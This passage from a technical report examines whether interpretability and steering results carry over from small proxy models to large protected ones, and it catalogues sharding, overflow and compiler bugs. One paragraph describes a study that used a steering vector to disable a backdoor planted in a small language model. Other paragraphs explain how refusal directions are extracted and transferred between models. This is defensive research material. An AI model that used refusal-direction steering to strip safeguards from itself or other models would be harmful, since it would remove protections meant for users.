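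A proxy can also be too small. In *Olmix* (2026), proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked data mixtures much as billion-parameter models did, with a correlation above 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters. Small proxies do save compute, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that ranking datasets with 4-million-parameter models takes about a hundred-thousandth of what the billion-parameter target needs. For some abilities, a larger proxy may not help. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 datasets across 14 model sizes and found that results on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, were difficult to predict at every size. The targets in all these data studies had about a billion parameters, so the studies are evidence that rankings hold from millions of parameters to a billion, but a frontier model may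 be hundreds of times larger than that.

### Do findings about a model's insides carry over?

Upadhyay and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that safety and interpretability results transfer reliably from small models to large ones. Their main example is a study of steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Researchers found a vector that disabled a planted backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters, then used a small learned network to translate it for two other models. The translated vectors cut the backdoor's success rate in those models from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent, but the larger model had only 3 billion parameters.

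A broader test gave worse results. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method builds a "function vector" from examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and adds it to the model's activations so that the model does the task without examples in the prompt. With the original default settings, only 20 percent of the combinations of model and task reached 90 percent of the accuracy that five examples in the prompt would give. Searching for better settings for each combination raised this to 52 percent. Bad settings therefore accounted for much of the failure, but almost half the combinations still fell short, and some models did not respond at any layer.

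A test on a small model may overstate how well a method works on a larger one. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo. Steering worked significantly better on the smaller model in 8 of 16 configurations and on the larger model in 2.

Armstrong and colleagues have the best evidence that something found in one model can carry over to another. They worked with a refusal direction, which is a model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Adding it to the model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. They ran the same prompts through two models, fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and used the map to transfer the direction. They then compared its effect with that of the second model's own direction.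 Averaged over 100 pairs of models, the transferred direction had 2 percent of the own direction's effect when the map was fitted only to school mathematics problems, and 54 percent when it was fitted to ordinary questions. Adding some harmful and harmless requests to the ordinary questions raised this to 102 percent, and 16 of each were enough. Differences in model size hardly mattered. A direction from a model with 1 billion parameters had 101 percent of the effect of the own direction in a model with 70 billion.

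Fitting the map requires activations from the target, which researchers can't freely collect from a protected model. They don't need to collect them to find the refusal direction. Armstrong and colleagues built that direction directly in the target from the same 32 prompts, and it recovered 97 percent. An exported graph could do this inside the enclave without returning any activations.

These results cover single directions. Circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task, seem to transfer less well. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used circuits from smaller models to predict those in larger ones across two model families and six tasks. This partly worked, but less well for harder pairs. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, offer a possible reason. On a standard similarity measure that runs from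 0 to 1, the models they compared scored 0.875 in the layers before they settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. They expect findings about how models process their input to carry over, but not most findings about late reasoning.

A proxy's type of attention may matter more than its size. In the older design, every attention head has its own keys and values (the data that it searches and retrieves). In grouped-query attention, several heads share them to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined six models and found that attention type predicted the shape of a circuit better than parameter count did, with grouped-query models concentrating the work in one or two heads. Usama and Chang's results seem to conflict with this, since intervening on a single head changed at most 20 percent of answers in grouped-query models, compared with a maximum of 43 to 63 percent in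 the older kind. It is therefore unclear which design relies more on single heads. But both papers give reason to prefer a small proxy with the same type of attention as the protected model over a bigger one with a different type, and so to accept disclosing some of the architecture.

### A steering experiment that runs and means nothing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding a refusal direction to a protected model's activations makes it refuse harmless prompts. She develops the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. Her code runs 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, subtracts the average harmless activation at layer 14 from the average harmful one, and scales the difference to a fixed length. It then adds the result at layer 14 while the model answers 64 harmless prompts, and counts the answers that start with a typical refusal word. Most of Qwen's answers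 do. She then exports the code for the protected model, which has 80 layers, activations of a different size, and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens and numbers them).

The graph runs on the protected model without an error and returns a count of 0 out of 64. The protected model also has a layer 14, and the graph computes the direction from that model's own activations, so the direction has the right width. The tokenizer is ordinary Python and stays on the research side, so the graph receives the researcher's prompts as token numbers. Each of those numbers also exists in the protected model's larger vocabulary, so they don't cause an error either.

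The choice of layer alone could explain the zero result. Layer 14 is halfway through the proxy but less than a fifth of the way through the protected model. Moving to layer 40, the halfway point, might not help. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, steering at the halfway point worked on Qwen2.5-7B but had no effect at any strength on the 72-billion-parameter version, which also has 80 layers. Steering three quarters of the way through could make the larger model refuse every harmless prompt. Checking that the chosen layer contains the concept would not establish that steering works there. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a simple classifier could read a concept from the activations with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer from 0 to 25, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

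The steering vector's fixed length could also be the problem. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering vectors worked at a length of about 211 in a Qwen model and 20 in a Llama model. A length copied from one to the other would be wrong by a factor of ten, making the vector either too weak to do anything or strong enough to risk ruining the text. She could set the length as a multiple of the model's typical activation, as Armstrong and colleagues did, but the multiple they needed still ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 across their models.

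The difference between the two models' tokenizers causes the most damage. A number that stands for "Hello" on the proxy might stand for a fragment of a Korean word on the protected model. Her two sets of instructions therefore reach the protected model as scrambled fragments, and the "refusal direction" is the difference between those two scrambled sets. The token number she uses to recognise a refusal also means something different on the protected model, so the count could be zero even if the model refused every time.

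She might mistake the zero for a discovery and conclude that the protected model's refusals don't depend on a single direction, perhaps because its safety training was better.

A few more outputs would protect her from this. The model's average prediction error on her prompts would be very high if the text were scrambled. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts without steering would show whether her count works; Armstrong and colleagues dropped one model as a steering target because it refused only 9 percent of these. She could also have the graph take the layer and strength as inputs, then try three layers at five strengths each, the same grid that revealed where the 72-billion-parameter model responds. Repeating each setting with a random direction of equal length would show whether any large enough push has the same effect. All these outputs total 32 numbers, few enough to pass almost any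 gate.

In effect, she would be exporting the search for good settings along with the method. Armstrong and colleagues' procedure worked on 10 of their 11 models once each had its own layer and strength, and the exception rarely refused anything. That is a good reason to trust a procedure developed on a proxy, but not the layer and strength that worked there. If every setting in the grid still returned zero and the controls looked normal, she could start to take the result seriously, though refusal might still depend on several directions at once, which she would not have tested.

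## Which shape and sharding errors can be caught without the weights?

The graph in the steering example ran because its tensors happened to fit the protected model. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the laboratory must also shard it, or split its tensors across many chips, and a research graph has to fit that split too. Whether it fits depends mainly on the sizes of the tensors and on which chip holds which piece. A researcher can know both without the weights, so she can check for many shape and sharding errors before submitting the graph.

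### A multiplication on two chips

Suppose a layer multiplies the activations 1, 2, 3 and 4 by four weights that all equal 1 and adds the products. A single chip doing all the work gets 10. If two chips each hold two of the weights, the first computes 1 + 2 = 3 and the second computes 3 + 4 = 7. To get the total, they need a collective, a communication step in which all the chips involved take part. Here the collective is an all-reduce, which adds the partial results and gives each chip the sum.

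If the programmer forgets the all-reduce, the first chip continues with 3 and the second with 7. If the programmer calls it twice, both continue with 20. All of these numbers have the right shape and data type, so no shape check can find either mistake. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), named after a system Amazon uses to check training runs, reports a real case of the second mistake. When eight chips shared each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent open model, some gradients went through an extra all-reduce and came out eight times too large.

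Engineers usually arrange the chips in a grid, called a mesh, and split something different along each axis. *Scale up on multiple devices*, a guide to the JAX-based library Flax, divides the batch of data along one axis of a two-by-four mesh and the model's parameters along the other. Larger systems may also put different layers on different chips.

PyTorch keeps track of all this with the distributed tensor, or DTensor. According to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.tensor* (2025), each DTensor has a label for every axis of the mesh. "Shard" means that each chip holds a slice, "Replicate" a full copy, and "Partial" a partial result, like the 3 and the 7 above. PyTorch uses the labels to insert the right collective, so the programmer doesn't have to remember the all-reduce. But when a programmer labels a tensor that is already on the chips, PyTorch does not check by default that the label is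 correct. If it is wrong, the tensor's behaviour is undefined, according to the documentation.

The order of splitting also matters. Suppose a tensor with eight rows is split across a two-by-two mesh of chips. Splitting along the first mesh axis and then the second puts rows 3 and 4 on the second chip, while the opposite order puts rows 5 and 6 there. A program that assumes the wrong order when it reassembles the tensor will put the rows in the wrong sequence, but the shape will again be correct.

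### Why a graph may not run on another layout

An exported graph can include the number of chips it will run on. JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations* gives an example in which a graph exported for eight chips raises an error when called on one. The graph can still run on eight chips in a different arrangement, because it refers to numbered logical devices and JAX redistributes the inputs. A researcher who develops on eight chips therefore can't submit the same file to a model that runs on 16. She can export the graph again for 16 chips without having them, because JAX accepts array shapes in place of arrays and an abstract mesh, which has only a shape and axis names. JAX can also export for a type of chip that her machine lacks.

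An exported JAX function must normally run on the same number of devices it was exported for. But if a researcher exports it for a single device and leaves out all sharding instructions, it can run on inputs spread across many chips, and the compiler decides how to split the work. This would suit the workflow well, since researchers could ignore sharding altogether. However, the documentation's example only takes the cosine of four numbers on four chips, which doesn't show that a compiler would find a good split for unusual research code on a frontier model.

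Software versions may cause more trouble than chip counts. Under JAX's compatibility guarantee, an exported graph will run on versions up to six months newer than the one that made it, but only up to three weeks older. An enclave that admits only tested and signed software could easily be more than three weeks behind the researcher's version. The researcher would then have to export with the enclave's version, and so keep an identical set of software outside. That is probably worth the effort, since 35 percent of 400 sampled program failures in a study of a Microsoft platform, cited by Wen and colleagues, came from differences between the developer's environment and the platform's.

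DTensor also needs a rule for each operator to determine how the output is split, given how the inputs are split. If no rule exists, the program fails. Yang explained in an August 2025 post that DTensor will not gather the whole tensor onto every chip instead, which would be slow but would work. At that time, the rules covered the important operators in models like Llama 3, but not every operator in PyTorch. Code running on an unsharded proxy never uses these rules, so a researcher using an operator without a rule would first see the error when she tried to shard the model.

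PyTorch has an experimental feature for adding a missing rule. The documentation's example is softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Its rule allows any split except along the dimension that softmax sums over. If a researcher's rule allowed that split too, each of 16 chips would normalise its own slice, and the probabilities would add up to 16 instead of 1. Some people avoid writing a rule by removing the labels before their own routine runs and restoring them afterwards. *How to avoid casting DTensor to Tensor before calling a custom operator* describes code that does this because the routine would otherwise use the full tensor's size instead of the local piece's. The conversion had become the slowest part of that code.

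### Eight heads on 16 chips

Suppose a proxy and a protected model each have 8 key-value heads, the parts of an attention layer that hold the keys and values, and each head is 128 numbers wide. The proxy runs on 8 chips, with one head on each. The protected model runs on 16 chips, so it has too few heads to put one on each chip.

The export may fail if 8 key heads are split across 16 chips, because 8 is not divisible by 16. But many programs store the keys of all the heads side by side in 8 × 128 = 1,024 columns, which do divide evenly among 16 chips. Each chip then gets 64 columns, or half a head. An attention score is a sum of 128 products, so each chip adds only half of them. If a later line requires heads 128 wide, the program stops there. If that line instead reads the width from the chip's slice, the program applies softmax to the partial sums and returns a tensor with a plausible shape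 but wrong values.

If the tensor has a separate dimension for heads, PyTorch can split it without an error. The first eight chips get one head each and the others get none. PyTorch's documentation states that the last pieces may be empty and describes uneven splitting as experimental. If the model has 64 query heads, four per chip, and each key-value head serves eight of them, the first two chips both need the first key-value head, but the second chip has the second one. Code that uses the head on its own chip would use the right head on the first chip and the wrong one on the next seven, and would have no keys on the remaining eight.

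The usual remedy is to copy each key-value head onto two chips. Training then needs one more collective to combine the gradients of the two copies, or they will drift apart. A one-line test can tell the researcher in advance whether simple splitting or copying will work:

```
assert kv_heads % chips == 0 or chips % kv_heads == 0
```

It has to count heads. The same test on columns would have passed the layout with half a head per chip.

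### Thirteen rows that stand for no token

The last layer of a language model has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, which produces that token's score. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,003 tokens. To spread the rows evenly over 16 chips, engineers add 13 rows of zeros, making 100,016 rows, or 6,251 per chip. A proxy on one chip needs no padding, so code written on it may fail to account for the extra rows.

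A row of zeros always gives a score of 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the 13 rows of padding add 13 to the total that softmax divides by. If the exponential for the correct next token is 148 and those for all the other real tokens add up to 50, the model should give the correct token a probability of 148/198, or 0.75. With the padding it gives 148/211, or 0.70, and the loss on that token rises from 0.29 to 0.35. The program raises no error, and a researcher might spend a week trying to find the cause of the difference.

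How bad this gets depends on the weights. Without padding, softmax gives the same probabilities if every score falls by the same amount, so a trained model's real scores could all be far below 0, and the padding would then take almost all the probability. With random weights, the real scores are likely to be close to 0, so their exponentials add up to about 100,000, and the 13 added by the padding only raise the loss from 11.5130 to 11.5131. A full-shape model with random weights, the most expensive proxy, would therefore almost certainly hide this bug.

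The researcher could expose this error by filling the 13 padding rows with "not a number" (NaN) and running the model forward once. If the softmax counts those rows, every probability becomes NaN. If the code first replaces their scores with minus infinity, as it should, the output is normal. Wen and colleagues similarly fill every parameter with NaN before loading a model's weights, so that any parameter the loader skips is obvious.

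### Sizes that depend on the data

Some sizes are unknown until the graph runs. When a researcher declares such a dimension as variable, JAX adds checks for any conditions the code depends on. For example, if a function needs an even number of columns, the graph checks for that on every call and reports the remainder if the check fails. The researcher can find these conditions before submission and pad her data to meet them. Yang reported in August 2025 that compiling DTensors with variable sizes did not yet work well in PyTorch. DeepSeek-V3's training step was later captured with varying batch sizes, which suggests that this has improved.

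Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check because the number of tokens each chip receives depends on the weights as well as the data. Suppose 16 chips hold four experts each and the router sends each of 8,192 tokens to two experts. That makes 16,384 assignments, or an average of 1,024 per chip. A program might reserve room for 1,280 on each chip. If the trained router sends 2,000 to one chip, 720 don't fit, and the program either drops them or stops. Yang noted that DTensor had no label for such an uneven split, which he called "jagged sharding", and the current documentation doesn't list one either.

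A random router spreads tokens fairly evenly, so random weights hide this fault too. The researcher can set the router's scores by hand to send all 16,384 deliveries to one chip, which tests whether her code can handle the worst case. She can't learn from this test how unevenly the protected router will spread tokens from her prompts.

### Checks that need shapes but no weights

| Check | Needs | Catches | Misses |
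|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tensors | An ordinary computer | Mismatched sizes, missing sharding rules | Wrong values of the right shape |
| Fake communication between chips | An ordinary computer | Errors on only some chips, wrong collectives | Network faults, wrong data in transit |
| Simulated chips with real arithmetic | An ordinary computer and a small model | Missing or repeated all-reduces | Faults in routines written for the real chip |
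| Compiling for the target layout | The enclave's compiler | Wrong chip count, unsupported operators | Wrong answers from a valid program |
| Memory estimate | The graph and its sizes | Tensors too big for a chip | Uneven routing, memory lost to fragmentation |
| Random weights at full shape | Nearly the protected model's own hardware | Crashes, many hangs, actual memory use | Errors that need trained weights to show |

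Fake tensors take the least compute of these checks, but they can't detect wrong values in a tensor of the right shape. Wen and colleagues found that loading the open model gpt-oss-20b into one training framework swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of its 32 experts. The matrices were square, so no shape check caught the error. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, and the loss then fell as usual. In the workflow, the laboratory loads the weights, so it would have to find this kind of bug itself. It could test its loader outside the enclave with a dummy weight file in which each number encodes its own row and column.

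Researchers can simulate many chips in two ways. JAX can run several processes on an ordinary CPU, each simulating several devices, such as four processes with two devices each. The simulated devices perform real arithmetic, so a forgotten all-reduce gives a visibly wrong answer on a small model. PyTorch's test code includes a fake communication group, in which one process can act as chip 5 of 1,024 and every collective returns immediately without moving any data. This takes almost no computing resources at any scale, but the numerical results are meaningless.

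With the fake group, a researcher can list the collectives for each simulated chip and look for differences. All the chips have to perform the same collectives in the same order, or some will wait for a message that never comes. Yang described how this can happen even when the source code is correct. If each machine compiles the model for itself, the compilers can make different decisions, and the job can hang until it times out. PyTorch's CommDebugMode tool also counts collectives, though it does not yet support all of them. A test could use it to check, say, that each layer performs exactly two all-reduces.

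A laboratory would do well to run the enclave's compiler outside the enclave too, because exporting a graph does not turn it into chip instructions. Compiling for the target layout requires sizes but no weights, and it can expose operators or shapes that the chip's routines don't support. JAX's export step catches some of these problems earlier by rejecting custom routines whose stability JAX does not guarantee, unless the researcher turns that check off. JAX also warns that a saved graph must come from a trusted source, because the graph may call any custom routine registered in JAX's library.

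A memory estimate is simple for the weights, but temporary tensors can be far larger than anyone expects. In one of the cases that Wen and colleagues investigated, training DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on rows of a few hundred tokens and ran out of memory when rows reached 4,914. A single operation in the backward pass had requested hundreds of gigabytes. For b rows of L tokens, with n key-value entries per row, its size was

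```
(b·L) × (b·n) × 512 numbers, at 2 bytes each
```

This formula matched all 16 failed requests in the logs, allowing for rounding by the memory allocator. With four rows of 4,914 tokens and, for illustration, one entry per token, it gives 368 gigabytes. Wen and colleagues worked it out after the crash by reading the code and running a test of about three minutes on one machine. But the formula contains only sizes, so software that adds up the sizes of the tensors in a training graph could have flagged the problem before the run.

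### Comparing many chips with one

Silent mistakes most need a reference to compare with. Runway's *Why Distributed Training Is Hard* describes bugs in manual sharding as "almost always silent", and the obvious way to find them is to run the same model on one device and compare the results. The comparison is difficult because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so even a correct run on many chips never matches exactly.

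*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets the tolerance by running one training step twice on a single device, the second time with the inputs changed by about as much as rounding would change them. The difference between the two runs shows how much rounding errors grow from layer to layer. *TTrace* then runs the same step on many chips, starting from the same weights and data, reassembles each tensor from its pieces, and compares it with the single-device version. Any difference much larger than the one caused by rounding points to a bug. To find where the bug started, *TTrace* gives each part of the model the same input in both versions, so that an error in one part can't spread to the next.

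Their tool detected 14 silent bugs, 11 known and 3 new, in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training library, and a companion library. Eight bugs computed something incorrectly, such as scaling the loss by the wrong factor. Four communicated incorrectly, for instance among the wrong group of chips, and two left out necessary communication. One of the eight computation bugs resembled the vocabulary example. A faulty mask made chips pick the wrong rows when they shared the table of token embeddings. The tool found this bug in 54 seconds, whereas it took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to cause a 3 percent difference in the loss curve.

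TTrace suits the workflow because it needs no trained weights. Its mathematical argument that rounding errors stay small applies to a model with freshly randomised weights. In the experiments, rounding errors were about as large as the precision of the number format, while the two bugs the paper plots caused errors about a hundred times larger. Its main limitation is that the reference has to fit on one device, so a researcher would have to test a smaller version of the protected model.

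Exported graphs also let researchers compare the single-device and multi-device versions of a model without running either. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that takes both graphs and tries to prove that they compute the same thing. One of the rules it applies is that if chips multiply matching slices of two matrices and then add up the results, they get the same answer as one chip multiplying the whole matrices. When the proof fails, Scalify reports the operations whose inputs match but whose outputs don't, along with the line of code.

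Scalify took 2 minutes and 37 seconds to check Llama-3.1-405B on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. It caught 17 of 19 bugs that Zulkifli and colleagues had reproduced from real systems. Twelve of the 17 were missing or unnecessary all-reduces, or collectives among the wrong chips. The two bugs it missed arose outside the step that builds the graph. Scalify also found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's frameworks.

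A laboratory could run such a check at the gate, since it needs only the two graphs. Zulkifli and colleagues have so far shown it only on inference graphs, and some ways of splitting a model, such as putting different layers on different chips, would need more work. Scalify may also fail to verify a correct graph, which would delay legitimate research. Another tool, TrainVerify, proves the equivalence of training plans, but according to Zulkifli and colleagues it takes days on Llama-3.1-405B. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) cautions that tensor comparisons, like TTrace's, provide evidence of equivalence but not proof.

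All these methods compare one version of a program with another, so they miss a mistake that is in both. If a researcher averages over the wrong dimension, she will get the same wrong average on one chip and on 16. Wen and colleagues therefore take their reference for a model's layers from its official release rather than from the training framework under test, but a researcher with a new method has no official release to compare it with.

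### How much can researchers remove before submission?

The best figures come from Wen and colleagues, who found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, while preparing five open models for training on three frameworks. In 14 of the 61, a layer broke when the program split it across chips, packed several documents into one sequence, or used a different chip routine. Nine of these were first found by testing a single training step, one by reading the code, and the other four only in full runs. Six of the 14 were silent, a smaller share than Runway's remark suggests, and all six were found without a full run.

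These figures may slightly overstate how well the workflow would perform. The one-step test used the first few layers of each model with their real weights, on the same kind of chips as the full run, but researchers working with a protected model would have to use random weights. TTrace's results suggest that tests with random weights can catch most sharding bugs, but the padding example shows that they can miss some. The margin between correct and faulty steps can also be narrow. In Wen and colleagues' tests, correct steps differed from the reference by up to 3.44 times the measured noise, and faulty ones by as little as 4.35 times.

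Pure shape errors should hardly ever reach the enclave if the laboratory gives researchers the model's dimensions, the chip layout and matching software, or runs the checks for them on a trusted server. Researchers should also be able to avoid most wrong or missing collectives if they have some chips outside the enclave and a small reference model. A reasonable guess is that careful testing would catch ten in 14 of all sharding errors before they reach the enclave. Many researchers might never deal with these errors, because a central team could maintain the sharded model and review only new operators and their sharding rules.

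The four problems that Wen and colleagues found only in full runs all had visible symptoms, which is better than a wrong result that looks right. On a protected model, though, the researcher would have to work out the cause of each from whatever the enclave was allowed to return.

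## Which failures appear only on the full-size model?

Wen and colleagues first found 21 of their 61 problems in full training runs. Nine of the 21 depended on the length of the text, and three were hangs in jobs that ran on several machines. All but one of the 21 had visible symptoms, such as a crash or a loss that turned into NaN. Silent problems, which produce wrong answers that look normal, are hard to detect in a full run because there is no correct run to compare it with. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed the checks for stable training.

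Few of these failures strictly needed the full-size model, though. Wen and colleagues traced 50 of the 61 problems to the code responsible, with the help of smaller-scale tests. A researcher's own small tests often miss a failure because they use short inputs, one machine or random weights. If she knows what causes such failures, she can often design a small test that triggers them. Testing only the model will not be enough. *torchtest2 (2026)*, which presents a tool for checking a model before training, found that such a tool could not catch 15 of 18 silent training errors from a public collection. The 15 included compiler bugs, faults in distributed training and data lost in transfers between GPUs.

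### Three billion scores

Software often numbers the elements of a tensor with 32-bit integers, which go up to about 2.15 billion. A language model produces one score per vocabulary entry for every token it reads. With 32,768 tokens and the padded vocabulary of 100,016 from the earlier example, the scores exceed that limit:

```
protected model:  32,768 × 100,016 = 3,277,324,288 elements
limit:            2^31 − 1         = 2,147,483,647
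proxy:             4,096 ×  32,000 =   131,072,000
```

The proxy's tensor has about a sixteenth as many elements as the limit allows. On the protected model, the program computes the correct positions for the first 21,471 tokens. Partway through the next token's scores, the position number wraps around to about minus 2.1 billion, and the chip tries to access memory far outside the tensor. The run then usually stops with an "illegal memory access" error. If the address belongs to another tensor, the run may continue with wrong numbers.

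This failure can't be predicted from memory use, because the whole tensor takes only 6.6 gigabytes at two bytes per score. In *Illegal memory access due to tensor bigger than int32 elements*, the TensorFlow user Pierre_Beaulieu reports training with a batch size of 4,096 using a fifth of an 80-gigabyte GPU's memory, but doubling the batch size crashed the program. In *The CUDA kernel of torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss fails*, a PyTorch user got the same error from the standard loss function when the input was too large, and avoided it by splitting the input into pieces.

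Sharding can hide the problem. If each of 16 chips holds 6,251 of the vocabulary's columns, it has only about 205 million scores. The laboratory's own code could run like this for months, until a research graph gathers all the scores on one chip to rank them.

The researcher can catch this failure without the weights. A script can multiply the dimensions of every tensor in her graph and flag any tensor with more than 2,147,483,647 elements. She can then test the operations that use the flagged tensors on a single GPU with random numbers.

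### Overflow and lost updates

Models usually store each number in two bytes, as either FP16 or BF16. FP16 cannot hold anything above 65,504. BF16 reaches about 3 × 10^38 but keeps fewer than three significant digits.

If the average loss is 2 per token, the total over 32,768 tokens is 65,536, which FP16 stores as infinity. The proxy's total over 4,096 tokens is only 8,192, which FP16 can store. A bug report in Red Hat's *nn.CrossEntropyLoss overflow with FP16 and minibatch* describes a similar failure, in which PyTorch's loss function worked on a long FP16 sequence but returned infinity once the input had a batch dimension.

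That overflow depends on sizes the researcher knows, but one that depends on what the model has learned is harder to anticipate. The attention scores that Wortsman and colleagues studied grew with model size and passed 10,000 in the runs that diverged. FP16 can hold a score of 10,000 but not its square, so code that squares the scores could work on a small model and fail on a large one. Random weights probably won't produce such values. A simple test is to multiply the proxy's activations by 100 or 1,000 just before they enter the new code.

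BF16 has the opposite weakness, because it can round small changes away. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the optimiser updated BF16 weights directly at a learning rate of 0.000005. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step, 92 percent kept their old value, while the loss looked normal. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000005 to such a weight has no effect. People keep weights in BF16 during training to save memory, but a small proxy has memory to spare, so a researcher may never use BF16 weights in testing.

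### Compiled code and eager code disagree

The protected side always compiles the graph, and compiled code doesn't give exactly the same results as eager code. Yang, writing as ezyang, gave the main reason in August 2025. Eager PyTorch rounds to two bytes after every operation, while the compiler merges neighbouring operations and skips the rounding between them. For example, BF16 has no number between 256 and 258, so adding 1 to 256 and then subtracting 256 gives two answers:

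```
eager:     256 + 1 → 256 (rounded)        256 − 256 = 0
compiled:  256 + 1 = 257 (kept precise)   257 − 256 = 1
```

Here the compiled answer is the correct one. PyTorch has a setting that makes compiled code reproduce eager rounding, but other differences would remain because the compiler may use a different matrix multiplication routine or add numbers in a different order.

Tiny rounding differences can noticeably change a result even when nobody has made a mistake. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports tests on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that always picked the most likely next token. Changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version changed its accuracy by up to 9 percent and its answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. One rounding difference near the start can change a token, and all the later reasoning follows from it. If a protected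 model refuses 5 percent more prompts after an intervention, the researcher should check that she ran both conditions on the same hardware with the same batch size.

Compiler bugs can also make a model give wrong outputs without raising an error. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, counted 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports over one year. In 57 of them, compiled models silently gave wrong outputs, almost as many as the reports of compiler crashes. One such bug stopped OLMo, an open language model, from converging in training. Li and colleagues then studied 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. The largest group, 25 bugs, involved code that changes a tensor in place while another variable refers to the same memory. Five existing testing tools together found only about a third of the bugs in the paper's benchmark.

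Most of these bugs can appear without a large model. Li and colleagues classed 23 of them as errors in generating code for the chip, and all 23 appeared when compiling a single operator. But 13 of the 23 appeared only with extreme inputs, such as very large tensors or values, which a small proxy may never produce. Because the gate allows only a fixed list of operations, a laboratory could test each one with huge tensors and extreme values before researchers use it. These tests would still miss bugs that depend on a particular sequence of operations.

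Engineers normally check whether the compiler caused a failure by running the same model eagerly and comparing the results. In *Ways to use torch.compile*, ezyang warns that this may be impossible for a model that fits in memory only because of the compiler's optimisations. The workflow rules out the comparison for every protected model, even one that would fit without those optimisations. Even with full access, teams at Meta and IBM needed "a few days of intense debugging" before their compiled and uncompiled training runs matched, according to PyTorch's *Maximizing training throughput*. They then confirmed the match by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in four variations.

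### NaNs that vanished when someone looked

In December 2025, a user described a particularly awkward failure on PyTorch's forum, in *NaNs with torch.compile (inductor, mode="reduce-overhead"), OOM with backend="cudagraphs"*. The user was training a very large model, built from thousands of small custom modules, on more than 40 machines with eight GPUs each. The training used a mixture of FP16 and higher precision, and the outcome depended on how the user ran the model:

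| Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Eager | Normal |
| Compiled, default mode | Normal |
| Compiled, "reduce-overhead" mode | NaNs after some training steps |
| CUDA graphs without the compiler's optimisations | No NaNs, but out of memory |

The user could not reproduce the NaNs on a single machine. The model was so deep that the first NaN could appear far from the final loss, so the user added print statements and assertions to find it. These often caused graph breaks, which changed the compiled program, and the NaNs usually disappeared.

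The failure in "reduce-overhead" mode more likely comes from recording the GPU's work as CUDA graphs, or from combining that recording with the compiler's changes, than from the merged operations the user suspected. The default mode also merges operations, but it doesn't record CUDA graphs, and it worked. The fourth run doesn't rule out the recording, because it ran out of memory quickly and might have produced NaNs later.

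This is one user's unresolved report about PyTorch 2.4, released in July 2024. Company policy prevented the user from sharing the code, so nobody else could try to reproduce the fault. Other users have described failures with some of the same features. In *Torch.compile + DDP Multi-Node*, a compiled job on several machines had NaN gradients from its second pass through the data, while the uncompiled job ran normally. In *Torch.compile*, a job on only four GPUs began to produce NaNs after a software upgrade and became stable again at half the batch size. We can't tell from these reports how common such faults are.

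An exported graph has no graph breaks, so a print statement couldn't hide a fault in quite this way. Adding an output to the graph might hide one, because the compiler then has to keep a value it would otherwise have eliminated by merging operations.

The out-of-memory error in the same report is an example of fragmentation. The program failed when it tried to allocate 1.38 GiB, although PyTorch was holding 12.99 GiB that no tensor was using. PyTorch keeps freed memory for reuse, but a new tensor needs one unbroken block, so thirteen separate 1 GiB blocks, for example, can't hold a 1.38 GiB tensor. CUDA graphs make this worse by keeping private pools of memory that other parts of the program can't use. Such a job would appear to fit if its memory use were estimated only by adding up tensor sizes.

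### Three bugs in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is a rare public account of such faults at a frontier lab. The three bugs affected the systems that answer users' requests and made Claude's answers worse at various times in August and early September 2025.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a much longer context window. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16 percent on 31 August. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

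The second was a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug, in XLA, the compiler for those chips, is the closest to what a research graph might run into. Claude picks each token from only the most likely candidates, so the program has to find those candidates in a vocabulary spread over tens of chips. Anthropic used a much faster approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

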